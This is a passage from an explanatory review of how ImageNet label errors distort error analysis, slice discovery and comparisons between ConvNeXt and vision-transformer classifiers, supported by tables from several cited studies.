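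Some classes overlap in meaning. ImageNet has one class for African elephants and another for tuskers, which are any animals with tusks, so "tusker" is a correct answer for an African elephant. In a true confusion, by contrast, the model mistakes one thing for something similar, such as a French horn for a cornet. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) divides ImageNet's label errors in much the same way, and includes labels at the wrong level of detail, such as "mushroom" for an agaric.

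Volkov and colleagues trained seven annotators to relabel ImageNet's validation images and found that about 12% of the official labels are incorrect, 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one class, and 3.8% show nothing from any of the 1,000 classes.

Multi-label accuracy deals with much of this by accepting any correct label for an image. If a photograph shows a gull beside a bicycle, "bicycle" counts as a right answer instead of an error caused by clutter. It is also a more lenient measure, because a model can get credit for the bicycle without being able to recognise the gull. For a stricter test, Volkov and colleagues also crop each object from its picture and test models on crops that contain only one labelled object.

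### How a label problem becomes a failure slice

Slice discovery methods treat the official labels as correct. Eyuboglu and colleagues base their formal condition on accuracy inside and outside a slice, measured against the given label *Y*, whether or not *Y* is right. Any nameable group of images with bad or incomplete labels can therefore meet the condition.

Suppose 60 photographs labelled "desk" also show a computer monitor. A model answers "desk" for 33 of them, "monitor" for 24 and something wrong for three. Its official accuracy is 55%, but its multi-label accuracy, which counts either object as correct, is 95%. A search for failure subgroups could correctly describe these photographs as "desks with monitors", and the low official accuracy would recur on new photographs labelled the same way. The subgroup would even pass a causal test, because the model would probably answer "desk"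 if someone edited out the monitor. Only checking the labels would show that 24 of the 27 apparent errors are correct answers.

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, report a real case that is almost as extreme. They found that 797 ImageNet validation images also appear in the training set, always with a different label. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50 and of ViT-3B, a vision transformer with three billion parameters:

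| Model | Scoring | All images | Duplicated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Official label | 76.0% | 26.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Any correct label | 84.8% | 80.1% |
| ViT-3B | Official label | 89.5% | 42.5% |
| ViT-3B | Any correct label | 97.8% | 93.4% |

With the official labels, both models seem to fail badly on the duplicated images, with gaps of 49 and 47 points. The gaps shrink to less than five points under multi-label scoring, which was possible for 320 of these images.

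The official scores also exaggerate the difference between the models. ViT-3B led by almost 16 points on the duplicates, but by only five after Vasudevan and colleagues removed the duplicates from the training data and retrained both models. The ResNet had probably memorised more of the conflicting labels. ViT-3B was trained first on a much larger image collection, and on ImageNet only in a final round.

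A slice of wrong labels can still be useful to someone who wants to clean a dataset. Yu and colleagues used 886 test cases, 248 of which were planted slices of this kind. Such slices can be hard to find. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, the best combination of data for finding them in chest X-rays (radiology reports with scanner records) reached a precision-at-10 of 74%, only seven points above the baseline.

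### Experts review a model's last mistakes

Vasudevan and colleagues checked how many of a top model's remaining errors were real. They used 20,000 validation images for which earlier experts had listed all the labels they considered correct. The model, ViT-3B, still made 676 apparent mistakes on these images. A panel of five reviewed each one, discussed disagreements and voted.

The panel decided that 298 of the 676 were not clear mistakes, because the model's prediction was right or debatable, or the official label was faulty. In one case, the model had classified an unbaked bagel labelled "dough" as "bagel". In another, it had classified an ordinary-looking yellow car as a taxi. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, looked up its taxis and found that the car was one.

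That left 378 mistakes, which the panel sorted into four categories:

- **Similar classes (64.0%).** The model confused two things that look alike, such as a wall clock and a sundial.
- **Objects outside the label set (14.3%).** The model answered "hamster" for a chinchilla, which has no ImageNet class. The official label was "syringe".
- **Spurious correlations (13.8%).** The model answered "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no such computer.
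- **Atypical examples (7.9%).** The model mistook an unusual stove for a hamper.

The panel rated about 41% of the mistakes as major, meaning they would be obviously wrong to someone who knows the classes. So label problems explain many of a very accurate model's errors, but far from all of them.

The mistakes were spread across many pairs of classes. Most pairs occurred only once or twice, and the two most common, American chameleon with green lizard and Madagascar cat with indri, occurred five times each. A search within one pair of classes would therefore cover at most five errors. Patterns may exist across classes or in the training data. For example, ViT-3B mistook a hammer standing upright outdoors for a shovel, and the ten most similar images all showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

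The panel also reviewed Greedy Soups, a second vision transformer, and found a similar mixture of mistakes. In the count made before the panel reviewed its new answers, Greedy Soups corrected 209 of ViT-3B's 378 mistakes and made 170 new ones. Two transformers can therefore fail on quite different images, so a difference of this size between a ConvNeXt and a ViT would not by itself point to convolution or attention as the cause.

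Vasudevan and colleagues built a test for future models from 68 images on which at least three of four strong models made major mistakes. Older networks, including ResNets, mostly get 10 to 25 of them right, while ViT-3B gets none. ViT-3B's errors determined which images could be in the set, so these scores don't show that ResNets are better at hard images.

### Sorting errors automatically

A panel can't review hundreds of models. Peychev and colleagues therefore built a program that sorts errors into similar categories and ran it on 962 models. It checks the most harmless explanation first and moves on only if that fails:

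1. **Overlapping classes.** The program accepts an answer that means the same as the official label or includes it. It accepts "tusker" for an African elephant, but not "African elephant" for a tusker, which might be a boar.
2. **Several correct labels.** It accepts any other label that the experts listed for the image. Missing labels explain up to 60% of a model's official errors. The errors left after this step are the multi-label errors.
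3. **Similar classes.** Peychev and colleagues grouped most of ImageNet's classes into 161 families that an untrained person might mix up, such as brass instruments. An error within a family counts as a confusion between similar classes.
4. **Objects outside the label set.** The program uses CLIP to find the ten most similar training images. If any of them belongs to the same family as the model's answer, the picture probably shows something of that kind. CLIP then compares the picture with a list of names, some of which are not ImageNet classes. If one of those fits best, the program blames the label set.
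5. **Atypical examples.** It checks whether the image is on the list of atypical examples from Vasudevan and colleagues.
6. **Spurious correlations.** It checks whether the model's answer and a correct label often appear together in other images. "Ski" for a picture of a ski mask and mountains, with no skis, is an error of this type. The program uses 1,019 such pairs.

Any remaining error is an unexplained "model failure". The fourth step explains an error on a picture labelled "coral reef". The picture shows a butterflyfish that has no ImageNet class, and the model predicts "rock beauty", a related fish. The step does not explain a prediction of "shopping basket" for a picture labelled "barrow", because CLIP's best name for that picture is "shopping cart", which is an ImageNet class.

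Confusions between similar classes explained up to 88% of multi-label errors on living things but at most 50% on man-made objects. Spurious correlations explained up to 15% of the errors on man-made objects. More accurate models had a smaller share of unexplained errors. For man-made objects, this share fell about three times as fast once multi-label accuracy passed roughly 93%. For the best models, the program explained up to 85% of multi-label errors and 95% of official errors.

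To check the program, Peychev and colleagues compared its results with the panel's for the 378 mistakes by ViT-3B. The last column counts the errors that both put in the same category:

| Category | Panel | Program | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | 242 | 224 | 192 |
| Outside the label set | 54 | 49 | 20 |
| Atypical example | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Unexplained | – | 62 | – |

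The program's category matched the panel's for 73.1% of errors, excluding the 62 unexplained ones, but most of these matches were confusions between similar classes. The program found only seven of the panel's 52 spurious correlations, so its figures for that category are much less reliable. Peychev and colleagues reviewed the disagreements and clearly preferred the panel's category in only 32 of 85 cases, partly because the program is designed to pick the mildest explanation that fits.

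The list of atypical examples also favours some models, because it contains only images that ViT-3B or Greedy Soups got wrong. If a ResNet fails on an odd-looking whistle that both transformers recognised, the program can't count the whistle as atypical and may classify the error as unexplained. The effect is probably small, since the list has only 36 images.

### ConvNeXt and transformers at equal multi-label accuracy

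Peychev and colleagues used the program to compare the failure rates of 28 ConvNeXt models and 79 vision transformers, including ViT, Swin and EVA. A model's failure rate is the share of its multi-label errors that the program could not explain. Every model had a multi-label accuracy of at least 92% and was trained on a dataset of at least 50 million images.

The two families were similar overall. As multi-label accuracy rose, transformers' failure rate fell slightly faster than ConvNeXts' for organisms and slightly slower for artefacts. Peychev and colleagues speculate that ConvNeXts rely more on texture, which could help them tell similar species apart.

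A model that is better at telling similar species apart can have a higher failure rate, because the rate is the share of its errors that are unexplained. Suppose a transformer and a ConvNeXt each make 100 errors on organisms. The transformer confuses similar species in 80 cases, and ten of its other errors are unexplained, so its failure rate is 10%. The ConvNeXt confuses similar species in 70 cases, so it makes ten more errors of other kinds. If those ten are all unexplained, its failure rate is 20%.

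The explanation therefore fits the direction of the trend for organisms only if the ConvNeXts' advantage with texture grows as models become more accurate. Otherwise, it would predict a constant gap rather than a faster fall. It also doesn't explain why the transformers' failure rate falls more slowly for artefacts. Its premise is doubtful too, because ConvNeXt relied on texture barely more than a ViT did in tests by Burgert and colleagues.

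The models also differed in training data and size, so even a clear trend would not isolate the effect of attention. A lower failure rate doesn't mean fewer errors, because the comparison is between models with equal multi-label accuracy. The result is better evidence that strong models from both families make similar kinds of mistakes than that attention changes those mistakes.

### Wrong labels can look like shared weaknesses

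Models can make similar mistakes because of shared labels as well as shared weaknesses. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tested this by scoring ImageNet's official labels against a corrected set, as if the official labels were a model's answers. The official labels were least accurate on the factors where models do worst, such as texture and subcategory. On each factor, they were about as accurate as the best models.

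Label errors could make a model appear to have a weakness that it doesn't have, as an invented example shows. Suppose a ConvNeXt and a ViT each misidentify 10% of objects, whether or not the texture is unusual. The official label is wrong for 8% of all images but for 20% of those with unusual textures, and neither model ever gives the wrong official label. Each model then has an official error rate of 1 − 0.92 × 0.9, or 17.2%, on all images and 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 28%, on images with unusual textures. Both have an error ratio of 1.63 on texture, although unusual textures don't make either model misidentify more objects.

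Wrong labels can also make a real difference look smaller. If the ViT misidentified 20% of the objects with unusual textures and the ConvNeXt misidentified 10%, their official error rates on those images would be 36% and 28%. The ViT would make twice as many mistakes but appear to make only 1.3 times as many.

The high error ratios that Vishniakov and colleagues found for both ConvNeXt and ViT are therefore weaker evidence of shared weaknesses than they seem. They could partly reflect wrong labels in the test images, or in the training images, from which both models would have learned the same mistakes. The objects may also be hard for both annotators and models to identify. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that label errors may explain some of the models' biases, but leave open whether training on better labels would make models more robust.

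Bird photographs provide direct evidence that wrong labels inflate agreement. For *Elusive Images*, Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-50, a ViT and four specialised methods built on such networks, five times each. They call an image "elusive" if all 30 runs misclassify it. In CUB, a standard dataset of 200 bird species, about 220 of the 5,794 test images (3.8%) were elusive.

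Bird experts had found 262 wrong labels among the test images. For 129 of them, the true species was one of the 200, and 72 of those images were elusive. When Anderson and colleagues used the correct species, all 30 runs were right on 49 of the 72, and only eight remained elusive. Correcting the labels reduced the elusive share of the dataset from 3.8% to 2.7%, so nearly a third of the images that both kinds of network had seemed to get wrong were mislabelled.

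In ImageNet, models more often repeat the official mistakes. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled 31,250 validation images from 625 classes. The table compares two convolutional models with EVA-02, a vision transformer. The last two columns cover images with exactly one correct label:

| Model | Official labels | Corrected labels | Official label right | Official label wrong |
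|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetV2-XL | 85.3% | 86.5% | 92.7% | 28.6% |
| EfficientNet-L2 | 88.2% | 88.9% | 95.1% | 27.2% |
| EVA-02 | 90.1% | 90.0% | 96.4% | 26.8% |

When the official label is wrong, each of the three models finds the correct one only 27% to 29% of the time. These images may be harder than average, but training probably contributes too, because a model trained on ImageNet can learn its labelling patterns, including the mistaken ones. SigLIP 2, which learned from image–text pairs rather than ImageNet's labels, scored 34% to 35% on the mislabelled images, even though it did worse than all three models, or about as well as EfficientNetV2-XL, on the correctly labelled ones.

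Correcting the official labels also shrinks EVA-02's lead over EfficientNetV2-XL from 4.9 points to 3.5. Part of the change is automatic, because the corrected scoring gives every model credit for the 4.3% of images that have no correct label. The models also differ in size and training, so the remaining lead is not evidence that attention works better than convolution.

Corrected labels are not perfect either. Kisel and colleagues asked annotators to recheck difficult images for which GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, gave a different answer from theirs. About half the time, the annotators adopted its answer or added it to their own. Volkov and colleagues found that ImageNet's label errors carry over into test sets derived from it, so switching to a newer test set doesn't necessarily avoid them.

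### Confusions that run one way

Once the label problems are out of the way, true confusions remain, and these need their own measures. Anderson and colleagues measure how easily models confuse two classes by looking at the probabilities the models assign to both. For each class, they collect these pairs of probabilities over all its images, which gives two distributions, *P* and *Q*. Their score is

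½ · (KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P))

where KL is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A low score means that the classes are hard to tell apart. The common tern and Forster's tern, two similar seabirds, score 0.52, while the common tern and the American pipit score 35.91.

This score is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether a model mistakes common terns for Forster's terns more often than the reverse. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) studied that difference in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*. They compared about 83,000 human answers with neural networks' answers on pictures from 16 broad classes, altered in 12 ways, such as by adding noise or lowering contrast.

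If a model labels 20% of cats as dogs but 6% of dogs as cats, the difference for that pair is 0.14. Caglar and colleagues measured how many of the 120 pairs of classes had any difference, and how large it was on average when there was one. People had a difference in 71.2% of pairs, averaging 0.042, while the networks had one in 53.5% of pairs, averaging 0.141. A network tends to mislabel many kinds of picture as one of the same few classes.

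The first comparison used older convolutional models and ResNet-50s trained on distorted images. Caglar and colleagues then tested 15 newer systems, including vision transformers. Every model family showed the same contrast with people, so the pattern is not specific to convolution. The transformers had differences in just 46.9% of pairs.

The models' favourite classes also changed more with the type of distortion than people's did. A slice such as "animals mislabelled as dogs" might appear in noisy pictures but not in blurred ones, so a developer should search each type of distortion separately. Domino can help because it can distinguish cats labelled as dogs from dogs labelled as cats.

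The human figures come from 81 sets of answers and the models' figures from 1,569, and the number of pairs with a difference depends partly on how many answers each set contains. There are no matching human data for more than 16 classes, so for the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Caglar and colleagues could only compare models with simulated errors. On damaged pictures, the mistakes of a ResNet-50, a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt V2 were concentrated in the equivalent of about 4 to 24 classes, compared with about 46 in a simulation that spread errors broadly.
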